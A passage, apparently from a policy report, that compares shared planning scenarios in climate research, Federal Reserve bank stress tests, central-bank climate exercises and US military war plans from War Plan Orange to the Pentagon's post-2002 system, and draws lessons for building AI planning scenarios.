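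Researchers can keep using a scenario after it is retired. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, quoted a count of about 30 new studies a day in 2026 using RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, compared with about 20 a day using RCP8.5 in early 2020. The 2020 figure is higher than Pielke and Ritchie's average for 2020 and 2021, so the two counts probably used different methods. Research on climate impacts also lags behind the scenarios. Modellers produced the SSP emissions data around 2015, but impact researchers could not begin until climate centres finished running them in about 2020. The next IPCC report is due in 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time for impact studies based on the new set.

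The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, where van Vuuren works, explains in *New Global Climate Scenarios* that the Netherlands has no current reason to replace the older climate scenarios of its meteorological institute, KNMI. Both ends of their range remain possible, and KNMI will review them after the next IPCC reports. This is reasonable for a country building flood defences, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than expected. In the High scenario, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100, and around 2150 it is likely to reach the level researchers had previously projected for 2100. The Netherlands may therefore still need flood barriers built for the old worst case, but at a later date.

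The same reasoning applies to many studies that used RCP8.5. A study of how 3°C of warming would affect wheat harvests is still useful if warming reaches 3°C later than the scenario assumed, but a study of what will happen to wheat by 2080 "under business as usual" is not. Because researchers worked from named, published scenarios, readers can tell which studies need reinterpreting. This would be much harder if every research group had invented its own emissions scenario.

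AI planners would have less time for such corrections. A five-year gap between a scenario's data and the finished model runs was already awkward for climate research, and the AI Futures Project moved some of its forecasts by more than a year within three months. A shared set of AI scenarios would need a way to replace them quickly. It should also include at least two baselines (scenarios without new policy), because users who can find only one are likely to treat it as the forecast.

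### A large collection with a crowded middle

Unlike CMIP, the IPCC's working group on mitigation, which assesses ways to cut emissions, invites research teams to submit scenarios and accepts any that report the required figures and match recent history closely enough. Nappo (2026) reports in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that researchers submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios for the latest assessment, and nearly 1,700 passed this check.

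The working group adopted this approach to stay neutral. At a 2005 workshop, participants had warned of a conflict of interest if the IPCC both created and assessed scenarios. Under an open call, the IPCC does not have to decide which futures deserve study. However, nobody else has to decide this either, and researchers tended to study the same futures. About 90% of the scenarios use the middle-of-the-road story, SSP2. Most therefore have a world population of around 9 billion in 2100, although the United Nations' median projection at the time was nearly 11 billion. Some models also supplied far more scenarios than others, because there was no limit on the number from each.

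Part of this imbalance arises because models often cannot find a way to limit warming to a low level in a world of regional rivalry, and these failed attempts leave no scenario to submit. The collection therefore contains many ways of meeting the target in a moderately cooperative world and few in a hostile one. Governments reading it could conclude that a strategy works in general when it works only with good international cooperation. Nappo gives nuclear power as an example of a strategy that needs both large early investment and cooperation. He also warns against treating the collection's average as a probable future.

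The large collection can still support some conclusions well. In every accepted scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C, global emissions peak before 2025. Research teams had tried many routes, including delayed action, so their agreement is good evidence that the target required early cuts. The scenarios also reach similar targets with very different energy mixes, which suggests that governments have some choice about how to cut emissions. Findings like these depend on whether any team found an exception, and a lopsided collection is better evidence of that than of what is typical.

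CMIP's seven scenarios don't cluster in the middle of the range because their designers deliberately placed some at the extremes. Even so, four of the seven use SSP2, and none uses SSP4, the inequality story. Nappo discusses a compromise in which the IPCC would request scenarios according to a design that ensured enough of them for each story and each level of warming. One study of a collection built this way could separate the effect of the warming target from the effect of the social story, which is difficult with the current database. But somebody has to choose the design, and the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios to avoid making such choices.

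### What every scenario left out

A set of contrasting scenarios can share a mistake. Pielke and Ritchie trace the heavy use of coal in climate scenarios to reports from the 1980s that China and Siberia had almost unlimited cheap supplies. Later generations of scenarios kept this assumption, even in SSP1, the sustainability story. In its no-policy version, world coal use stays above current levels until after 2080. To meet a climate target, modellers then had to add enormous CO2 removals to offset emissions from coal that the world would probably never have burned.

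Neither choosing a different scenario from the set nor using all of them would have revealed this error. The people involved were a small group who met often. *Scenarios* reports that two of the three founders of the integrated assessment modellers' association had also been SRES authors. As in Morris and colleagues' example of a flawed conventional wisdom, the scenarios were different estimates that shared an error.

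The five stories also all omit AI, as commentators on the SSPs have pointed out. They vary population, economic growth, technology and international cooperation, but none deals with machines that can do a large share of human work. When researchers updated the population and economic figures in 2024, projected world output in 2100 stayed about the same in the middle-of-the-road story and fell in the two fastest-growing stories, while projected income per person fell by 10% to 25% in most of the five. Some of the AI forecasters described earlier expect machines to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030.

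Nobody knows whether this omission makes the emissions in the scenarios too high or too low. Faster growth and more data centres would raise energy demand, while AI research could make clean energy cheaper. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future could fall outside their range, but none of their seven scenarios includes AI as a possible cause. People building a set of AI scenarios could check for the same problem by listing the assumptions that all the scenarios share and asking someone outside their field which could be wrong.

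## Bank stress tests: one prescribed scenario and its omissions

A bank that does badly under its supervisor's scenario has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, whereas a climate research centre loses nothing if its model shows severe warming under a high-emissions scenario. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses one severe scenario to set this requirement for the country's largest banks. Using the same scenario makes the banks' results comparable, but the requirement does not reflect dangers the scenario omits, and banks can prepare for the scenario instead of for a crisis.

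### How a scenario becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in and left in. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors measure it with the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides this money by the bank's assets after weighting each asset for risk. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the weight is 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most company loans.

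A supervisory stress test estimates how far this ratio would fall in a severe recession. The Fed publishes a path for unemployment, output, house prices, interest rates and other variables over three years. Each bank supplies detailed data about its loans, securities and trading. The Fed's own models then project the bank's income and losses quarter by quarter for a little over two years. Since 2020 the result has determined part of the bank's requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

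buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and its capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the scenario. It plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over a year, which is another half a point, so its buffer is 3.5%. With the 4.5% minimum for all large banks, it needs $8 billion of capital. If it started with exactly that much and the scenario came true, it would lose $3 billion, pay its dividends and still have the $4.5 billion minimum. The eight US banks that matter most to the world financial system must also meet a surcharge.

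In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion for 32 banks. It projected that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank stayed above the minimum. The ratio fell 2.5 percentage points at Ally, 1.4 at Bank of America and 0.8 at American Express, according to the Federal Reserve's bank-by-bank figures.

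### Why a binding number favours one scenario

All 32 banks faced the same recession, so the difference between Ally and American Express comes from their businesses and from how the Fed's models treat them. If the Fed had given Ally a harsher recession than its competitors, Ally could fairly have complained that the choice of scenario had raised its costs. A single scenario also produces a single number, which a capital requirement needs. A supervisor with five scenarios would have to justify both the scenarios and a rule for combining their results.

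The first American test showed how valuable comparable results can be. In early 2009 investors could not tell which banks would survive their mortgage losses, so they assumed the worst about all of them. The Treasury and the Fed tested the 19 most important institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices, and published each bank's result. Ten were short of capital, by $75 billion in total. Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time and is now a Fed governor, reports in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten raised private capital within six months and that bank shares recovered.

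The scenario alone did not restore confidence. The government had already invested just under $190 billion in 18 of the 19 institutions, and it stood ready to provide more to any bank that could not raise capital privately. Investors therefore knew that a bad result would lead to a rescue. Without that support, naming the weak banks might have started runs on them.

Comparisons between years are harder, because the scenario changes along with the banks.

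| Severe scenario | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment rate | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield, low point | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Some of these changes are deliberate. The Fed sets peak unemployment at 10% or more even when the economy is strong, because borrowers look safest in good times and a milder scenario would let banks run down their capital just before a downturn. But a bank cannot predict how a new scenario will affect its buffer. The banks' combined capital ratio fell 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.6 points in the 2026 test.

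Since 2017, the Fed has also reduced the number of scenarios it uses, according to the GAO (2024), the auditor that reports to the US Congress. The law still requires at least two, a baseline and a severe one, but only the severe one determines the buffer.

### The fixed test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which applied from 2002. Both companies held far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

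Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found two main problems. OFHEO had estimated its default model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, and actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted. The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO based its house prices on those in a group of southern states between 1984 and 1993, which fell by 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Prices in the scenario also rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

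Frame and colleagues then ran the test with better models and the house prices that actually followed. The table shows when projected losses would first have exceeded the 0.45% capital requirement set by law for guaranteed mortgages.

| Model of defaults | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About early 2007 |
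| Re-estimated, with credit scores and other data added | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

A harsher scenario alone would have given a warning three quarters earlier, the best model alone five quarters earlier, and the two together about two years earlier. The outdated model therefore mattered more than the mild scenario. Nobody in 2006 could have known what house prices would turn out to be, and Frame and colleagues do not consider the test flawed merely because events were worse than its scenario. A scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible could cost more than it saved. They do criticise the scenario's early rise in house prices, which OFHEO could have avoided without foreseeing the crisis.

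The law made OFHEO test both a large rise and a large fall in interest rates, and the companies had to survive both. But both scenarios used the same house prices. A set of scenarios that varies only one factor can look thorough while sharing a mild assumption about another, much as the climate scenarios shared an assumption about coal.

The test also counted only mortgages the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

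Frame and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the law, which required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to repeat. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and had to go through a new public rule-making to change any of them. The companies could therefore calculate their requirement in advance and had less reason to invest in their own risk management. OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A published test can be kept up to date, but this one was hard for the agency to change, and the companies had the power to resist changes.

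### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing rise in interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had invested much of its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year, for example, loses about a fifth of its market value if new bonds pay 4%. The Fed raised rates quickly in 2022 to fight inflation, just as technology companies began to withdraw their deposits. In March 2023 the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within two days.

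The Fed's 2022 scenarios did not include this danger. The baseline showed what the Fed thought most likely, and the other scenario showed a severe recession. Fortune (2023) reported that the severe scenario missed the huge rise in rates. According to CU Times (2023), nearly all the earlier scenarios had combined recessions with falling inflation and falling short-term rates, and only those of 2013 and 2015 had rising rates.

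Silicon Valley Bank was not in the 2022 stress test and had never taken one, so a better scenario that year would not have exposed its weaknesses. The bank had grown quickly, and the rules that Congress and the Fed relaxed in 2018 and 2019 gave banks of its size more time before their first test.

Even if the Fed had tested Silicon Valley Bank against rising rates, the test might have missed the problem. The Fed projects capital, and only certain large banks have to count unrealised losses on bonds they might sell. Other losses on bonds reduce a bank's capital only when it sells them. Higher rates also improve banks' projected results by increasing the interest they earn on loans. All 31 banks in the 2015 test passed the scenario with rising rates. To detect the problem, a supervisor would have needed to include Silicon Valley Bank in the test, raise interest rates in the scenario, count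 the losses on the bank's bonds and assume that depositors would leave.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, led by Barr, found other warnings. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, and it also removed hedges against rising rates. Kitco (2023) reported that the bank failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risks from rising rates.

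The Fed's review partly blamed the looser rules. As quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), it concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, objected that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own rate increases. Both accounts are consistent with the omitted scenario being a minor cause. Supervisors had specific evidence about this bank but did not act on it firmly enough, and no common scenario could have corrected that.

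The 2026 scenario still has no recession in which the Fed keeps interest rates high because costs, such as energy prices, are pushing up inflation. Instead, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls by 1.8 percentage points. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test still captures the income banks earn from high rates but not the losses. Higher projected revenue is the main reason for the small fall in capital in 2026, so the omission may now make banks look stronger than they are.

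### Banks that learn the test

Banks can also optimize for a scenario that changes little from year to year. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the Fed's 2013 and 2014 tests and found that the projected losses of banks that took part in both were almost perfectly correlated. This is partly reassuring, since a bank with risky loans in one year usually has them in the next. But a test that largely repeats last year's result gives supervisors little new information. Glasserman and Tangirala also found high correlations between the results of different scenarios in the 2014 test, and suggested making the scenarios more varied.

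Banks can also exploit what they know about the test. In the late 2010s some of them bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They gave little real protection, because in an actual downturn a bank would have had to renew them just as their price soared. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

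Something similar could happen if a government required AI labs to prove they could survive the theft of a model, and the thieves in the required scenario always came in through the internet. A lab could pass by strengthening its network while leaving its staff, suppliers and buildings as vulnerable as before. Its test result would look better, and every other lab might also spend its security budget on its network.

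Coordination theory would predict a related danger in the bank test. If all banks know which assets have low projected losses in the models, they may all buy those assets, and the same shock would then hit them together. Barr also expects banks, like readers of any shared forecast, to spend less on their own risk models if the official one becomes predictable.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

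Banks see the same test as unpredictable. They know roughly what recession the test will assume but not exactly what results the Fed's models will produce for them, and a bank whose buffer rises from 3% to 4.5% has to find capital quickly or lend less. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, demanding that it publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment. The plaintiffs argued in the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that flawed models and a lack of transparency had caused needless swings in capital requirements.

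The Fed responded in April 2025 by proposing to average each bank's results over two years. In October it proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and any material model changes before using them (Federal Reserve 2025, staff memo). To leave time for this, it would start the projections from banks' positions at the end of September instead of December.

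Barr voted against the changes and became their main critic. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that they would turn the test into an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort. He argued that banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements but not to the parts that underestimate risk, so each round of comments will push requirements down. He cited Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent.

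A supporter on the Fed's board made the opposite case (Federal Reserve, 2025), arguing that publication would give people confidence that the test is fair and that public feedback would help the Fed improve its models. The Fannie Mae record partly supports this, since outsiders could establish exactly what was wrong with OFHEO's test only because OFHEO had published it. Fannie Mae is also an imperfect precedent for the Fed, which does not depend on Congress for its budget and intends to revise its test every year.

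Events in 2026 gave Barr some support. In February the Fed left the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels, when a new test could have reflected the banks' latest risks. The 2026 test went ahead but did not change any bank's buffer. This one-year delay in an orderly transition is much less serious than OFHEO's decade without an update, but it shows that public comment takes time even when nobody opposes a revision.

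The Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the package to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

Averaging delays increases in capital requirements when risk is rising. Suppose a bank's projected fall in its capital ratio is 2 points in one year and 4 points in each of the next two. Under the old rule, the part of the buffer that reflects losses would rise to 4 points after the second test. With averaging, it would rise to 3 points after the second test and 4 after the third, so the bank would spend a year with less capital than the latest evidence justified. The Levy Economics Institute points out that results have been improving, so averaging makes requirements slightly stricter for now.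 Averaging two editions of a scenario would be riskier for AI planners, because forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates.

The final rules also add a second scenario to one part of the test. Banks with large trading businesses face a sudden shock to market prices on top of the recession. According to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed will now run two such shocks each year and count whichever causes the larger loss. Suppose one shock costs Bank A $4 billion and Bank B $1 billion, and the other does the reverse. If the Fed ran only one shock, one bank would look four times as safe as the other, but with both, each has to cover $4 billion. A bank also gains nothing from a hedge that protects it against only one of the shocks.

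A supervisor can base a binding number on several scenarios if every bank faces the same set and the rule for combining the results is fixed in advance. If only the worst result counts, the rule resembles maximin and shares its weakness. Any scenario in the set could then raise a bank's costs, so the supervisor has to defend the plausibility of each one.

Critics still doubted that the Fed should use the test to set capital requirements at all. Senator Elizabeth Warren had said of the averaging plan, as quoted by Banking Dive, that "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Barr proposed separating the stress test from the setting of capital requirements. Fixed rules would set the buffers, keeping total capital the same, and the Fed could then vary its scenarios, run several, and keep the models confidential. He accepted that requirements would then fit individual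 banks less well, and suggested extra requirements for exceptional cases. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that his plan would abandon the move towards transparency and was inconsistent with the law.

### Exploratory scenarios

Supervisors have already used scenarios that do not set requirements. The Fed did so in 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic made that year's stress test scenario too mild. The scenario, published in February, had unemployment peaking at 10%, but by April the actual rate was above 14%. The Fed then added three paths for the pandemic recession, with a quick recovery, a slow one, and one interrupted by a second downturn. Depending on the path, projected loan losses for the 34 banks totaled $560 billion to $700 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell to a low of between 9.5% and 7.7%.

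The Fed still used the February scenario to set each bank's buffer, though events had overtaken it. It used the three new paths to support a precaution for all the large banks, limiting dividends and suspending most share buybacks. It published only combined results for the new paths, so no bank could complain that a hastily written scenario had singled it out. Planners could do the same, using one agreed scenario to set requirements that differ between organisations and several to decide on precautions that apply to all of them.

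After Barr became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2022, the Fed ran more exploratory analyses. These covered events that the main scenario omits, such as stagflation (high inflation during a recession) and the failure of large nonbank financial firms that trade with banks. The 2024 round assumed that five large hedge funds failed at once. The results changed no bank's buffer. Supervisors could use them to question a bank's managers, but this depends on supervisors being willing to press those managers, which they had not been at Silicon Valley Bank.

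The Bank of England has used exploratory exercises more systematically. In 2017 it asked British banks how they would cope with seven years of weak growth, very low interest rates and competition from new financial technology firms. The exercise had no pass or fail result. This slow decline would not have fitted the annual test, which is designed around a sudden crisis.

A later exercise, ending in 2024, covered about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. Each described what it would do in the same market shock, and the Bank of England compared the answers. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them. Every plan looked reasonable on its own, and the mismatch appeared only because all the firms had worked through one scenario. The lab, the cybersecurity agency and the standards body could find such gaps by working through the theft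 story together.

### Shared climate scenarios for central banks

Central banks have also built a set of scenarios together. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which eight central banks and supervisors founded in 2017, has published climate scenarios since 2020. They compare an early, orderly move away from fossil fuels with a late, disorderly one, and with a world that does little and warms more. The Bank of England used them as the starting point for a climate exercise with banks and insurers in 2021. A central bank without climate economists can use the same set, and an international bank does not have to prepare a different scenario for every country.

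The NGFS scenarios depend on estimates of how much warming reduces economic output. In November 2024 the NGFS adopted new estimates from a 2024 *Nature* study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. They projected that climate change would make world income about 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise be. Other researchers then found that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan strongly affected the results. Without that country, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the study in December 2025. The original team's corrected estimate for 2050 was 17%, with a much wider range of uncertainty.

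The error affected every scenario, because the NGFS had used the same relationship between temperature and output throughout its set. The damage from warming was therefore uncertain in the orderly scenario as well as in the hot one, and a bank that ran them all would have repeated the error each time. The error also spread faster because many supervisors took the new estimates from one source. As with RCP8.5, though, users could tell which results to revisit. A set of AI scenarios that took its job losses from one study would have the same weakness, and testing the set with a second, independent estimate would reveal more than adding another scenario based on the first.

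### Where an AI shock would fit

The Fed's 2026 scenario does not mention AI, but it would cover some of AI's financial effects, because a bank can estimate its losses from a fall in share prices without knowing the cause. If investors decided that AI companies were worth far less than they had paid, the result could resemble the test's 58% fall in share prices, along with losses on loans to those companies.

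Other effects would fit less easily into the scenario, in which unemployment rises while output falls, and the economy then recovers. If AI replaced many office workers, unemployment could rise while output grew, and people might stay out of work much longer than in an ordinary recession. Interest rates might also stay high if companies kept borrowing to build data centres, whereas the test assumes they fall. A bank with many credit card customers in office jobs and many long-term bonds would then lose money on both, as in the recession with high rates that the Levy Economics Institute describes.

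A supervisor could run this combination as an exploratory scenario without first deciding how likely it is. Using it to set capital buffers would be harder to defend, because banks could reasonably ask why their costs should depend on one disputed account of AI.

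## Military planning scenarios

Armed services compete for money, and each would gain by justifying its budget with a scenario that suited it. Defence ministries therefore have much the same problem as bank supervisors. They need common assumptions to compare the services' budget claims, but those assumptions may leave out the next war. American planners spent decades planning for one possible war with Japan, then drew up plans for a set of contrasting wars, and since 2002 have tried to make every service start from the same scenarios.

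### From a scenario to a budget request

Suppose an enemy sends 400 ships across a strait over ten days, and the defender needs to sink 200 of them. One air squadron can sink two ships a day, or 20 in all. If the attack comes without warning and the defender's submarines arrive too late, the defender needs ten squadrons. With a month's warning, the submarines arrive in time and sink 120 ships, and four squadrons can sink the other 80. If each service writes its own scenario to support its request for forces, the air force has a reason to assume a surprise attack, and the navy has a reason to assume a month's warning. A minister who receives both requests cannot tell whether the services disagree about how effective the weapons are or about how much warning to expect.

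GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) reports that in the 1990s each US military service analysed its needs with its own assumptions, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted. Meetings about priorities stalled over those assumptions. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, had no objective way to choose between a Navy proposal for more ships and an Air Force proposal for more fighters.

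Commanders write war plans for the forces they have today, while planning scenarios use the forces that the services expect to have at the end of the five-year budget (NDU Press, 2015). Planners also have to project the enemy to the same date. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, liked to say that since Vietnam, Americans had "never once gotten it right" in predicting the next war.

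### War Plan Orange

In 1904 the Joint Board, a committee of senior Army and Navy officers, began a series of plans for possible wars, most of them named after a colour. Red stood for Britain, Black for Germany and Orange for Japan. Some were little more than abstract exercises, but planners kept revising Orange until 1938. The historian Louis Morton describes their work in *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Second World War. Under Orange, the planners expected Japan to attack the Philippines, then an American possession. The garrison would hold Manila Bay for three or four months until the fleet could cross the Pacific and fight Japan from there.

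Orange worked as a reference scenario because the Army and the Navy each derived their own plans from the joint one. But the Army command in the Philippines wrote its own version, only loosely connected to the Joint Board's, and students at the Army and Navy war colleges wrote and wargamed others. War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, describes the variety of plans.

Working on one scenario for years let the planners correct an important mistake. In 1926 they dropped the assumption that reinforcements could sail straight to the Philippines, because Japan held islands along the route. By 1935 they planned to advance in stages through the Marshall and Caroline Islands, building bases on the way. American forces crossed the central Pacific in much the same way from 1943.

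Washington kept assuming that the Philippine garrison could hold out until the fleet came, because national policy required the Army to defend the islands and planners had no power to change that policy. The 1924 plan called for 50,000 men, more than a third of the whole Army, to sail as soon as war broke out. In 1928 planners estimated that Japan could land 300,000 men within 30 days. The defenders had 11,000 American and Filipino troops, a constabulary of 6,000 and 20 aircraft. In 1933 the officer commanding the defences of Corregidor, the island fortress in Manila Bay, wrote that sending the fleet early would be "literally an act of madness".

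By the late 1930s the Army wanted to defend a line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama, while the Navy wanted to attack. Maurice Matloff and Edwin Snell recount in *The War Plans*, another chapter of the official history, that the planners settled the matter in 1938 by leaving out the disputed points. The Navy gave up its references to an offensive war, and the Army gave up its demand that the president specifically approve operations west of Midway. The new plan did not indicate how long the fleet's advance would take, which was what the garrison in the Philippines most needed to know. The garrison surrendered in May 1942, after five months, and American forces did not return until October 1944.

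Orange also assumed a war between the United States and Japan alone, a situation that, in Morton's words, "never came to pass". Morton considers the assumption reasonable for its time. In the 1920s Germany had just lost a war, Russia was in turmoil and Britain had no wish to fight.

The planners did study one two-ocean war, Red-Orange, against Britain and Japan together. They knew it was unrealistic and often wrote as much in their drafts. But it made them consider which ocean should come first if the United States was too weak to attack in both, a question that did not arise in Orange. They recommended seeking a decisive victory in the Atlantic, where the stronger enemy and the most vital American territory were, and staying on the defensive in the Pacific. With Germany in Britain's place, this became the basic American strategy in the Second World War. The latest climate scenarios were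 all required to be plausible, a rule that would have excluded Red-Orange.

### The five Rainbow plans

After the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Joint Board asked its planners what the United States should do if Germany, Italy and Japan all became aggressive at once. In June 1939 the Board approved five plans, called Rainbow to distinguish them from the plans named after a single colour. All five assumed a hostile coalition, but they differed over whether the United States would have allies and where it would attack. The table follows Morton's account in *Europe Versus the Pacific*.

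| Plan | Major allies | Task in the Atlantic | Task in the Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the Americas north of latitude 10° south | Defend |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Limited help to the allies | Attack at once |
| Rainbow 3 | None | As in Rainbow 1 | Attack early |
| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend all of the Americas | Defend |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Send armies to Africa or Europe to defeat Germany and Italy | Defend, then attack |

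When war began in Europe in September 1939, Rainbow 2 seemed to fit best, because Britain and France were containing Germany. By April 1940 the Army planners had written four drafts of it. Then Germany overran western Europe, and Rainbow 2's offensive in the Pacific looked dangerous. The planners turned to Rainbow 4, which had held the lowest priority a month earlier, and completed it by the end of May, before France asked for peace in June. Defining Rainbow 4's situation in advance probably saved them time, although they had done little detailed work on the plan.

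Rainbow 5 came closest to the war that the United States fought from December 1941, but it assumed that France would still be fighting. None of the five approved descriptions mentions the Soviet Union, which later faced most of the German army. The planners had also misjudged which situation to prepare for first, and spent the winter on a plan they never used. An ensemble can include a scenario close to the actual future while planners put most of their work into another one.

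The armed forces could also foresee an event and be unprepared for it. The planners' 1939 study warned that Japan might open a war with a surprise attempt to damage major ships or block the fleet in Pearl Harbor, but the attack of December 1941 still surprised the fleet there.

The Rainbow planners had advantages that the Orange planners lacked, so comparing them is not a fair test of whether five plans are better than one. The Rainbow planners began in 1939, when the coalitions were already visible, while the main assumptions of Orange dated from before 1914. They also built on earlier plans, taking the route across the Pacific from Orange and the priority for the Atlantic from Red-Orange. According to *Rainbow* (Abrahamson 2005), a review of a book by the historian Henry Gole, exercises at the Army War College from 1934 also influenced the plans. There is also no way to observe how the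 United States would have fared in the war with only Orange. The histories do show that detailed study of one war and rough study of several others solved different problems.

### Common starting points since 2002

In the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mainly to fight two large wars at about the same time, one against Iraq and one against North Korea. According to NDU Press, one commission considered this useful for deciding which forces to keep after the Cold War. The Hart-Rudman Commission, however, objected that the two-war standard did not produce the forces needed for the varied smaller crises that were occurring.

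In 2002 Rumsfeld's Pentagon set up the system later called Support for Strategic Analysis. Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a US Army War College monograph by a former participant, explains that its founders wanted common assumptions, a wider range of wars than the Iraq and North Korea pair, and more involvement by senior leaders. For each threat, three Pentagon offices produced documents in increasing detail:

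1. The policy office wrote a planning scenario, which set out the threat, the enemy's abilities and the American objectives.
2. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officer, described how American forces would fight and what major units they would use, such as ships and fighter squadrons.
3. The cost-analysis office produced a "Detailed View", with the numbers and types of units that the services needed for their computer models.

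The services then used these documents as the starting point for their own studies of what forces to buy. GAO found that the system did not give leaders the support they needed to decide on the size and mix of forces. One reason was the level of detail. Offices wanted consensus and the services wanted precise data, so building and approving the Detailed View for a single threat took one to two years, and the result was hard to vary. The cost-analysis office stopped producing Detailed Views in 2012, and the Joint Staff stopped writing its part in 2015. By September 2018 no Detailed View was available for any threat. The services updated the older material themselves, so their results once again could not be compared.

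The services also had reasons not to question the starting point. Officials told GAO that the services had used their role in writing the documents to get their favoured forces included, and were reluctant to share analyses that might threaten those forces. All four tended to assume their units would be ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. When the Air Force did vary an assumption, by testing different rates of buying the F-35 fighter, it found that it could lower its risk by holding the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions.

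The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but attributed the system's problems to poor implementation rather than a fundamental flaw. It added that the services routinely varied their assumptions for internal use. GAO relied largely on official guidance and interviews, some of them with offices that had already withdrawn, so the reasons given for the failure may be partly self-serving. The missing and outdated documents are firmer evidence. An earlier GAO review had found that the Pentagon's 2006 defence review did not make the integrated comparison of force options that GAO wanted, despite having common scenarios.

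Using more scenarios did not solve the problem. The first scenarios listed variables and alternative settings for them, but officials removed the variables and settings in 2005, partly because nobody was using them. By 2010 the system had three alternative futures, each combining several conflicts over a decade. In 2011 the Pentagon had to find hundreds of billions of dollars in savings, the kind of decision the scenarios were meant for. But the Joint Staff and the cost-analysis office, which had both helped make the scenarios, used current operations and war plans instead. Fitzsimmons reports that many leaders doubted the scenarios, and that sets of overlapping conflicts were too complicated for meetings of a couple of dozen people.

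Fitzsimmons argues that one system of scenarios could not serve both leaders choosing a strategy and an office choosing the features of a new radar. The leaders need many rough scenarios and freedom to change the assumptions, while the office needs a few very detailed ones. The same problem would arise in AI planning. A standards body writing a test procedure has to know exactly what an agent can do, while a minister deciding whether to build a testing centre needs to see several different futures.

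### What replaced it

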